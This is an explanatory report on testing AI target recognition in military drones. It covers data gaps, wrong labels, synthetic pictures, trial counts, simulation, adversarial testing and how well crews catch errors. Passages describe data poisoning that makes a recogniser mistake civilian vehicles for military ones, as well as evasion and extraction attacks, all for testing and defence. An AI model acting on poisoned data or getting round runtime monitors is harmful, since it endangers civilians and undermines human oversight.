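In 2022, Maven's staff collected pictures for what were, in effect, the grid's empty cells. Manson told Bateman that they obtained more satellite images, trained the algorithms on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed technology companies for better versions overnight. Of more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022, only about two dozen were selected for Ukraine. The repair was real but narrow, because a column of tanks on a road is close to a single scene, and success on it is weak evidence that an algorithm can detect a lone tank under trees.

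### Ukraine and the Pacific since 2025

Newer evidence comes mostly from interviews, and comparable figures for each condition do not seem to be public. In 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said in Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He thought it would work well in a massive offensive, where the enemy has no time to hide. This is one manufacturer's estimate and he gave no test data, but it supports including camouflage in the grid as a separate condition, since a recogniser that does well against moving vehicles may be of little use against the same vehicles dug in under nets.

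American attempts to move Maven's algorithms onto drones ran into a sensor mismatch. In Bateman and Manson, Manson says that engineers took algorithms built to find things such as tanks in satellite imagery and adapted them with a huge amount of data on Chinese ships. The adapted algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, and the team showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. But she reports that automatic target recognition on these drones has not succeeded. She attributes this partly to late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so the data do not fully explain the failure.

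Ukraine probably has the largest stock of combat footage in the world. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours since 2022. In January 2026 Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, opened a "Dataroom" where developers can train models on battlefield data with Palantir's software. Such collections show smoke, mud, wrecks and real camouflage, which a test range can only imitate.

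Footage from the front has gaps too, and a buyer should check it against the same grid. Crews fly less in bad weather, so the footage probably shows little of it. They film what they are hunting, and many civilians have left the areas near the front, so ordinary traffic is probably scarce too. A recogniser trained on such footage might have a low rate of false alarms in an empty village but a high one in a town where people still drive to work. The Philippine figures suggest that the footage would also be an unreliable guide to a war on different terrain.

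### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that the labels are right, but people write them, often quickly and from poor pictures, so some are wrong. Scattered mistakes in the training labels mostly make the recogniser a little worse, while mistakes in the test labels distort the measurement of how well it works. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect recogniser would score only about 95%.

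Mistakes that the labeller and the recogniser share are more dangerous, because they raise the score. Suppose a test set has 100 objects labelled "tank", but ten of them are decoys that fooled the labeller. If the recogniser also identifies all 100 as tanks, it scores 100%, when the true figure is 90%. The test should have exposed those ten errors. A second labeller who looks at the same pictures may well make the same mistakes.

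Testers need ground truth, which is knowledge of what was really there from a source other than the picture. This is easy to get on a test range, because the testers parked the vehicles and can record which were rubber decoys. For combat footage, it may require a later visit to the site, an intercepted message or a clearer image from another angle. If none of these exists, the team should label the scene "unknown" and count it separately.

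Labels also go out of date. The Marine Corps University article *The Battle with Data* advises planners to keep their data clean and to track how current a system's training is. To do this, they need to store the date and source of every label. Neglect of this kind can last for years, as it has with the American target database. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database by 2020, and its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

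An enemy may also tamper with the labels. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of data poisoning, in which someone alters training data so that the model consistently makes a particular mistake, such as identifying a civilian vehicle as a military one. If the test pictures come from the same tampered source, the test will count that mistake as correct. This is another reason for government testers to collect their own test pictures.

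### Synthetic pictures

When real pictures are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. They might build a computer model of a missile launcher and draw it from every angle, in every season, or add snow to real photographs. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) describes such synthetic data as a possible proxy for real data that can shorten training but carries significant risks. Synthetic data appeals to the military because a computer can produce pictures for a hundred combinations of conditions in an afternoon, with labels that are correct by construction.

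A later paper, UNIDIR's *Governance Implications Synthetic Data International Security* (2025), is more guarded. It says that synthetic data can make a dataset larger, more varied and less biased, and are particularly promising in defence, where good data are scarce. But it cautions that synthetic data are not a cure-all and may worsen many of the problems they are supposed to solve.

Artificial pictures of snow contain only what their makers know about snow. If the makers have never seen how a tank's exhaust melts and blackens the snow behind it, the pictures will lack that detail, and the recogniser may learn to rely on some quirk of the drawing software. Such errors then repeat across thousands of pictures that can all be mistaken for evidence.

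To find out whether synthetic pictures help, testers can train the recogniser once with them and once without, then test both versions on real pictures. Suppose the version trained without them finds 40% of tanks in real snow, while the version trained with them finds 90% in artificial snow and 55% in real snow. The synthetic data have produced a useful gain of 15 percentage points in real snow, but the test report should not give 90% as the system's accuracy. A cell of the test grid that holds only synthetic pictures still counts as empty, because they can reveal a weakness but can't show that the recogniser works in those conditions. For example, a recogniser that fails in easy artificial fog is unlikely to work in real fog.

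### What to do about an empty cell

The team can collect data or restrict use. Sometimes collecting data only requires keeping what would otherwise be deleted. When Maven's staff wanted to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted at first, but the staff got the data and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports and buoys, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Data collected in peacetime will still miss an enemy's best decoys and disguises, because the enemy will save them for war.

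A restriction must use terms that a crew can apply, such as "do not use when snow covers the ground". Software can also enforce limits on height, camera angle, location or season by withholding its labels outside those limits. A crew cannot obey "do not use against decoys unlike those in the test", because they cannot recognise such decoys at the time. The assurance case should state conditions like this as assumptions that may be false.

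Restricting use also reduces the number of tanks the software finds. If the unit in the snowy theatre switches its recogniser off whenever there is snow, the software will find 285 tanks in 1,000 instead of 565. Whether that is sensible depends on the use and on the rate of false alarms in snow, which recall doesn't measure. An analyst who would search the pictures anyway loses little from software that finds only 40% of tanks, provided that it rarely labels a tractor as one. If a drone attacks on its own, missing a tank is a military setback, but mistaking a tractor for a tank can kill people. The grid should therefore give both recall and the false alarm rate for every cell.

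Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require a similar document, a standard "model card", before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the representative training data, the known ways the system fails and its suitable uses. A completed grid would supply most of that information, and a buyer could compare rival products cell by cell.

The grid does not cover conditions that nobody thought to list. Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), a UNIDIR report on data problems in military autonomous systems, is named after the kind of failure they cause. The combine harvester that scored as a tank would be missing from a grid made by people who had never worked near a wheat field in July. A team can find some of these conditions by asking people who have lived in the area which vehicles and objects are there each month. It will still miss some, so someone also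 has to watch for new conditions once the system is in service.

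## Testing before fielding and how much evidence is enough

A recogniser trained on suitable data still has to work inside a drone, in bad weather, against an enemy and with a busy crew operating it. Testers usually test for these difficulties one after another, starting with the cheapest test, because a fault found using stored pictures costs far less to fix than one found on a test range.

Two U.S. Department of Defense documents cover the sequence. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains the rule about four separate data collections, sets requirements for operational testers. The February 2025 guidebook advises developmental testers.

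### The model on stored pictures

Testers run the finished model on pictures its developer has never had access to and compare each label the model gives with ground truth. This method can cover thousands of scenes, so it is the best source of separate error rates for snow, thermal cameras and decoys.

Testers can also change each picture slightly, for instance by dimming it or shifting it a few pixels, and count how often the label changes. If it changes often, the model's average score is a poor predictor of whether it will label the next picture correctly. For some models, mathematicians can prove a limit on the worst error, using what engineers call formal methods. The proof covers only changes that someone has described mathematically, which is easy to do for brightness but hard for a camouflage net.

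A system can score well on the wrong measure. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose contract rewards a high chance of detecting an attack. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, false alarms increase, and the detector may become unusable. A drone contract that pays for recall alone would similarly encourage the company to deliver a recogniser that reports tractors as tanks. The guidebook advises testers to find out what the developer is trying to maximise and to warn the programme manager if that goal doesn't suit the mission.

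Testing a model on stored pictures can't show how it behaves as part of a machine. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers may test the model alone, but they must test it with the rest of the system.

### The model inside the drone

Testers next load the model onto the drone's processor, play recorded video through the real electronics and check what reaches the operator's screen. Many faults at this stage come from how the parts work together, even though each part works properly by itself. If the label arrives half a second late while the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, it may appear ten metres from the vehicle.

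Some developers add a monitor that checks whether the model is reliable for each picture. When a picture looks too unlike the training data, the monitor switches to a simpler program or hands the decision to a person. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It could stop the operator from being shown the combine harvester as "tank, 98%", but it also gives testers more to check. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, they need to verify that the monitor detects in real time when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens quickly enough, that the backup can do the job, and that combining the parts doesn't cause new problems. If the backup is a person, testers also have to consider fatigue and reaction time.

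A bench test like this can find delays, overheating and faulty connections, but not the effects of vibration, dust or a weak radio link in flight.

### Simulation and how to validate it

A simulator lets testers try situations that would be too dangerous, rare or expensive to arrange, such as losing the radio link just as a bus drives between a drone and its target. The Department of Defense manual calls for using simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions, as a complement to live data.

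Simulation can reasonably replace a live trial if the live trial is impractical and the simulator has already predicted live results correctly in similar conditions. A fault found by a simulator without that record still deserves attention, since engineers can check whether it is real, but a clean result from such a simulator is weak evidence that the system works.

Checking a simulator has three parts. Verification establishes that the simulator calculates what its designers intended. Validation establishes that its results match the real world closely enough for a given purpose. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulator for that purpose. A simulator accredited for testing lost radio links is therefore not automatically acceptable for testing recognition in snow.

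To validate the drone's simulator, testers could plan 60 flights, half of them in snow, and write down the simulator's predictions before anyone flies. Otherwise, developers could adjust the simulator afterwards to reproduce almost any result. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will find 92% of tanks in clear weather and 88% in snow, but the drone actually finds 90% and 55%. The testers might accept the simulator for clear weather, but they should reject it for snow. Once the developers have improved how it models snow, it has to be tested on new flights, because the developers will have used the old ones to fix it.

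Testers should compare the individual misses of a simulated system and the real one, as well as their totals. A simulated drone and a real one can both find 90% of tanks but miss different ones, which suggests that the simulator gets the right figure for the wrong reasons.

### Live trials

In a live trial, the drone flies over real vehicles on a range. This tests the camera, processor, radio and airframe together, in real light and wind. Live trials can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate.

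The main weakness of range tests is that there are few of them. Each range is also only one location. Safety rules keep civilians away, so the ordinary traffic that causes false alarms is missing unless the testers bring it in.

### How many error-free trials are enough

Suppose the drone picks a wrong target in a share *p* of its attacks. The chance that one trial goes well is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, ten trials will all go well about 60% of the time, so ten successes in a row prove very little. The chance of 59 in a row is just under 5%.

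Testers who see 59 trials without an error can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. "95% confidence" means that a drone with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than one time in 20, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

To find the number of trials for any error rate, set the chance of a clean run equal to 5% and solve for *n*:

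(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05)

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up. For small error rates, 3 divided by *p* gives nearly the same answer. The table also shows how many trials are needed if testers allow one or two errors, numbers that take a longer calculation.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials with no errors | Trials with one error | Trials with two errors |
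|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A single error thus raises the number of trials needed by more than half. If one occurs in a test of 299 trials, the team can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6%.

Testers should decide before the first flight how many errors they will allow. One error in 473 trials is enough to claim 1% if the team planned the test that way, but not if it adds another 174 trials after seeing an error, because that gives a bad drone a second chance to pass. A drone with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass at the first attempt 5% of the time, and the second chance raises this to about 7.6%. If the company repairs the fault, the new version is a different product, and its count of clean trials starts again from zero unless the team can show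 that the old ones still apply.

The zero-error test also fails many good systems. A drone with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would complete 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time. A buyer who wants good systems to pass has to pay for a longer test that allows some errors.

The same reasoning weakens the assurance case for the drone that needs an operator's approval. That case claimed that no more than 3% of attacks would be wrong, based on a test in which ten out of 430 were wrong. At 95% confidence, that result only shows that the rate is below about 3.9%. With ten errors, the test would have needed about 560 approved attacks to support the claim.

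### Trials that are not independent

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Successive frames of a video, which the condition grid counts as a single scene, are far from independent.

Statisticians measure how alike the trials in a group are with a correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated trials and 1 for exact copies. If each group holds *m* trials, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. For example, 300 pictures from ten scenes, with 30 frames of each and a correlation of 0.9, have an effective number of 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 11. If the system makes no errors, 300 independent pictures would show that its error rate is below 1%, but these 300 show only that it is below about 24%.

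Repeated runs of one simulated scenario have the same problem. If nothing varies, the software will usually give the same answer each time, so 10,000 runs count as one trial. If only the wind varies, the runs test the software in many winds but only one village. A new trial needs a different place, time and arrangement of vehicles and, ideally, a different individual tank.

The number of live flights used to check a simulator also limits what its results can show. A simulator that correctly predicted the outcomes of 59 independent flights might still be wrong about almost one flight in 20. Even a million simulated runs without an error couldn't then establish an error rate as low as one in 1,000, because the simulator could miss errors far more often than that.

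The trials also have to resemble a random sample of future missions. For example, 299 error-free flights in summer don't support any claim about winter. A team would need 287,040 error-free trials to show an error rate below 1% separately in each of the 960 cells of the condition grid. Nobody will fly that many, so testers have to reserve most live trials for the conditions where errors are most likely or would do the most harm, and report those results separately.

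### Deliberate attack and deception

Average performance is a poor guide to how a system will perform against an enemy who looks for its worst case. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods. With standard statistical designs, testers infer performance between the tested conditions, which tends to make a machine-learning model look more predictable than it is.

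In adversarial testing, each result determines the next attempt. A tester might start with a picture of a tank that the recogniser labels correctly and try 100 small changes, such as a branch over the gun or a stripe on the turret. The tester keeps the change that lowers the recogniser's tank score most, then tries 100 more on the altered picture. After several rounds, the recogniser may label the tank a truck even though any soldier would recognise it. Software can automate the search, but according to the guidebook, the tools rely on an accredited simulator being available. Testers should then paint the stripe on a real tank and fly over it, because the weakness may exist only in the simulator.

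The Department of Defense manual makes such attacks part of live-fire testing, which examines how a system survives attack and how much damage it does. Testers must include evasion (deceiving a system while it is in use), data poisoning, and interrogation and extraction, which are two ways of getting information out of a system. For instance, an enemy could show a captured drone thousands of pictures to learn which disguises work. Under the manual, testers should also seek contracts that give them access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They could then calculate which changes would be most damaging, while an enemy might have to guess.

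The results of these attacks can't be read as an error rate. If 12 of 200 disguises fool the recogniser, it won't necessarily fail on 6% of missions, because the testers chose the disguises to cause failure and the enemy will reuse the ones that work. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the testers know only that one team didn't find a weakness with the time and tools it had.

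### Trials with real crews

The last trials use the soldiers who will operate the drone, with the training and instructions that ordinary units will get. A new operator may not know that the recogniser performs poorly at dusk, which a company engineer knows from long experience. The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to examine workload, response times and how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for.

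Crew trials can show that a warning is confusing or that proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them. They can't fully reproduce fear, exhaustion or the habits that form after months of correct proposals. The 430 approvals in the assurance case may not be independent either. If they all came from one crew, they are weak evidence about how another crew would decide. Testers have to measure separately how many errors crews catch, by planting errors on purpose.

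### What the American rules require, and whether they still apply

Neither document sets a required number of trials in its main procedures. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to define what counts as adequate for each system, and it suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the conditions where the system will be used. The amount of testing depends on the risk. The test plan must describe the datasets, the performance measures, the simulations and their validation, the approach to testing people and software together, and how the military will monitor the system later. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for the programmes the office oversees.

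The manual mainly covers supervised learning, the method used to train the drone's recogniser on labelled pictures. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own actions, until test procedures for them mature. This leaves a considerable gap, because most AI agents now use a generative model and so fall outside the manual. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the congressional auditor, lists "agentic AI" alongside automatic target recognition among the military uses it examined. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy.

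*DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), showed the manual still in force in July 2026, with no recorded change. As of June, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no replacement for the guidebook. In May the developmental test office's website stated that the office had no formally approved policy on AI yet and referred readers to the guidebook. The department issued a manual on developmental testing for cyber security in February 2026, but it still has no equivalent for AI.

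As of March 2026, Pentagon officials planned to revise the department's wider test policies by the end of the year, according to the web page for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which tracks the Pentagon's responses. A programme manager should check the current text of those policies before writing a test plan.

### Whether to shorten the tests

The argument for changing the rules is that they were developed for aircraft and ships that carry people and keep the same design for years. A drone's software may change every few weeks, so if a test report takes six months, it describes a version that no unit still flies. A cheap drone can also crash without killing a pilot, so its owner can accept more breakdowns and learn from them. Delay also leaves soldiers fighting with whatever they already have.

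GAO supports part of this argument. It compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use detailed digital copies of the product and collect user feedback continually. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

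These practices mostly move testing earlier and stop teams from repeating work. They don't reduce the number of independent trials that a claim needs. The Department of Defense manual already tells testers to use all relevant data, including results from the contractor and from developmental tests, and to automate as much as possible. Pooling results is sound if the trials used the same software in comparable conditions.

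The Pentagon's newer programmes go further. The Department of War's 2026 AI strategy includes Swarm Forge, a competition to find, test and scale new ways of fighting with AI in repeated rounds. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on an October letter about Project Agincourt, the plan for an autonomous warfare command. The letter promises that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand, but it gives no start date for operational testing.

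Shorter tests are more likely to miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100 missions, a test of 299 independent missions will miss it 5% of the time, while a test of 59 will miss it 55% of the time. A drone that picks a wrong target in 2% of attacks would pass the shorter test about 30% of the time and the longer one about once in 400 attempts. A commander therefore has much less reason to believe a drone is safe if it has passed only the shorter test.

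Independent checking is already limited. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes another GAO report, which found that the operational test office oversaw just 15 of about 110 active programmes on one of the fast routes to fielding. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also cut back the office, arguing that this saves money, and that the office has removed its public reports from its website. Two members of Congress objected that publishing the findings helps ensure critical faults get fixed. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

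Shorter tests make sense for faults that mainly damage equipment, such as a motor that overheats, because units will notice those quickly and report them. Units may not notice when a system picks the wrong target. A crew that destroys a tractor from several kilometres away may record a destroyed tank, and the error will remain in the combat record as a success unless somebody establishes what was there.

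## Measuring how many errors operators catch

The assurance case for the drone depends on crews rejecting 80% of wrong proposals, so the programme needs good evidence for that figure. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that just including a person in an automated decision is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

Combat records can't supply it, since they count most missed errors as successes. Testers have to know beforehand which proposals are wrong.

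### Planting known errors

The basic method is to show crews a stream of proposals, some deliberately wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. The crews work in a simulator or on recorded missions.

1. Collect recorded missions and establish ground truth for every object in them.
2. Choose wrong proposals that represent each kind of fault in the failure chain, such as mislabelled vehicles and outdated database entries.
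3. Mix them at random into correct proposals, at the error rate expected in service.
4. Give the crews the screens, records, radios, time limits and interruptions they would have in service, and brief them in the same words their unit will hear.
5. For every proposal, record the decision, the time it took and what the crew consulted.
6. Compare the decisions with ground truth. Count a rejection as a catch only if it came while someone could still have stopped the attack.

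Testers need ground truth for the whole stream because the recogniser will also make mistakes that nobody planted. If a crew correctly rejects one of these but the testers believe the proposal was correct, the testers will record a false rejection.

Mistakes that the recogniser made in earlier tests are better material than invented errors, which are often too easy to catch. Any crew will notice a bus labelled "tank" in bright sunshine. To test for an outdated database entry, the testers should put the old entry into every record that the crew would consult in service. The correct information should appear only where it would in reality, such as in new imagery that someone has to request.

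In some test cases, the software should fail to flag a problem, for instance by missing a tank or not warning that an entry is seven years old. Crews need a way to report what it missed. A test with only wrong proposals would not show whether crews rely on the software for such warnings, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike.

It also helps to show the wrong proposals to a few experts who have the same information as the crews but unlimited time. If the experts miss 15 of the 50 errors, crews need better information to catch those 15 in ten seconds, because better training is unlikely to help.

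The recorded times show whether the catch rate would hold at a faster pace. Suppose a crew takes 8 seconds to approve a proposal and 45 seconds to reject one, because rejecting it means zooming in and calling headquarters. If a new proposal arrives every 10 seconds, each rejection puts the crew four proposals behind.

### Why the catch rate needs a second number

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, uses both the catch rate and the false rejection rate to distinguish a discerning crew from one that rejects everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI output.

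In this theory, each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the crew. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but they overlap with correct ones. A real tank under a net may look odd, and a harvester in haze may look like a tank. The crew rejects any proposal that looks more suspicious than some threshold. If it lowers the threshold, it catches more errors but also overrules more correct proposals.

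Discrimination (*d*′) measures how well the crew can tell wrong proposals from correct ones, and response bias (*c*) measures where it sets its threshold for judging a proposal wrong.

*d*′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The drone's test crew caught 40 of 50 errors (80%) and rejected 30 of 450 correct proposals (6.7%), so its *d*′ is 0.84 − (−1.50), or 2.34. Its *c* is 0.33, and a positive *c* means that the crew leans towards approving proposals.

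The first four rows of the table show what happens if the crew keeps the same discrimination but moves its threshold.

| Crew | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Correct proposals rejected, out of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trusting | 60% | 1.8% | 8 |
| As in the test | 80% | 6.7% | 30 |
| More suspicious | 95% | 24% | 109 |
| Very suspicious | 99% | 49% | 222 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 450 |

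A crew that rejected 80% of all proposals at random would also catch 80% of the errors. Its *d*′ would be zero, and it would overrule 360 of the 450 correct proposals.

The two problems have different remedies. A commander can move the threshold with an order, such as "if in doubt, don't fire". Better discrimination requires sharper pictures, more time or another source of information. When errors come from a shared database, wrong proposals may look no more suspicious than correct ones. In that case, the crew's *d*′ for those errors is about zero, and an order to be more careful would mostly make the crew reject more real tanks.

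A catch rate can be misleading by itself, as real data from outside the military show. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When wrong AI advice contradicted a person's first answer, the person rejected it 80% of the time, the same rate as the drone crew. But people also rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted their first answers. Those two rates give a *d*′ of only about 0.4, so people were mostly sticking to their first answers.

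The 80% covers only the AI errors that people initially disagreed with. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. People initially disagreed with it in 13% of cases, and in the other 10% they had already made the same mistake, which the advice confirmed. If nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, people caught 80% of 13 errors in every 23, or about 45% of all the AI's errors.

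They also compared AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If the two disagree, a second person decides, again without the AI's influence. This raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. But in the cases where the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital might welcome that trade-off, but an army that considers hitting a school far worse than missing a tank probably wouldn't. The army would overlook the problem if its test report gave only overall accuracy.

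A recommendation can also shift an analyst's threshold, meaning how much evidence the analyst considers sufficient, without changing the total score. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that software that recommends an answer affects this threshold and therefore which errors the analyst makes. When software instead helped analysts weigh hypotheses, their thresholds stayed about where they were without AI. Testers can look for a shift by having some crews judge the same pictures without the software's labels.

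### How many errors to plant

If crews catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 90%. If the true rate were 66%, crews would catch 40 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and if it were 90%, they would catch 40 or fewer about as rarely.

If operators catch 66% of errors, the low end of that range, they approve 17 of the 50 wrong proposals. With the same false rejections, 3.9% of approved attacks are wrong, which is above the assurance case's limit of 3%.

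Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors. If crews caught 160 of 200, the interval would be roughly 74% to 85%. Dividing the errors by type widens the interval for each type. If crews caught eight of ten errors of one type, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Keeping errors as rare as they are in service makes the test long. If 2% of the software's outputs are wrong, 50 errors require 2,500 cases, or about 42 hours at a minute each. The 2,450 correct cases make the estimate of the false rejection rate much more precise. If the rate is 6.7% again, its interval is only about 5.7% to 7.7%. The crews would also make about 163 false rejections for every 40 catches. A commander who saw those figures without explanation might conclude that the crews were obstructive and press them to approve more.

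Testers can finish in 500 cases if they raise the error rate to 10%. This is reasonable for comparing two screen layouts, but the result shouldn't go into the assurance case, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

The 50 errors should also be spread over many crews, because one crew's decisions on different errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the formula used for repeated video frames shows that ten crews with five errors each provide about as much information as 28 independent errors. Two crews with 25 errors each provide only about as much as nine. The report should give each crew's results as well as the average, since an average of 80% can include a crew that approves almost everything.

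### The nine-country study and the West Point cadets

Few experiments have tested how people use AI advice in military tasks. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw drawings of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

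In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the text described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. But these figures combine correct and wrong advice, so they measure how willing people were to change an answer, not how well they caught errors. There is also some evidence on ability. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.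 Test crews should therefore not have more background in AI than the ordinary units that will use the system.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

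| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the trials analysed, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. The last row comes from a statistical model that covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. Its percentages are about twice as high, but cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

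The 8.3% leaves out errors that cadets missed without changing their answers, so we can't conclude that they caught the other 92%. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it, the cadet had no reason to change it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the later rounds, then in 100 trials with wrong advice they would start with 77 right answers, change about 8 of them to wrong answers and finish with 69. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so by the same calculation they would finish with about 34.

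The figures for correct advice need even more care. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer to match it. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the 516 trials they analysed are close to the expected total for AI advice of any kind. Four of the nine conditions used AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would produce about 524 such trials. The 45% therefore seems to include people who were right the first time and had no reason to change. If so, it is not a false rejection rate, and it can't support the claim that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice.

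The comparison between cadets and the public is more reliable, because the counting method was the same for both. It suggests that a military population can resist wrong advice better than civilians of a similar age and education. It doesn't establish that West Point's training was the cause, because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were more common.

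Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. Crews who hear that their software "passed operational testing" may also approve more of its errors, so a test of how many errors they catch should use the same briefing they would get in service.

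The experiment also differed from an operator's job in ways that probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants formed their own judgement before they saw the advice, while an operator working through an approval queue sees "tank, 98%" first. The advice was wrong about half the time, which would be unusual for a fielded system. The cadets were looking at drawings, with no lives at stake. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. The 8.3% figure therefore can't replace a measurement with the drone's own crews.

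### When a crew overrules correct data

A false rejection can mean a missed tank, but it can also kill civilians if a crew overrules the system's correct warning that a target is civilian.

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. According to a 2024 paper on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

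Navy training favoured human decisions over the system's, the opposite of the Army's approach with Patriot. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, but told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact didn't reply correctly. In signal detection theory, this rule sets the crew's threshold in advance.

Accounts differ on why the Vincennes crew didn't act on the information on its screens. The 2024 paper says the crew didn't seem to recognise the information, while Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected it. A crew that never noticed the altitude reading needs a better display or fewer distractions, but one that saw the reading and disbelieved it needs practice in judging when the system is reliable.

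Testers can't distinguish these cases from a tally of approvals and rejections, so they also need to observe the crew. They can record the screens and voices, track where each person looks, and replay the mission afterwards, asking what each person knew at each moment. Short workload ratings during the test can show whether people make more mistakes when they feel overloaded. General questionnaires about trust are less useful. In the West Point model, neither participants' attitudes to AI nor their background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

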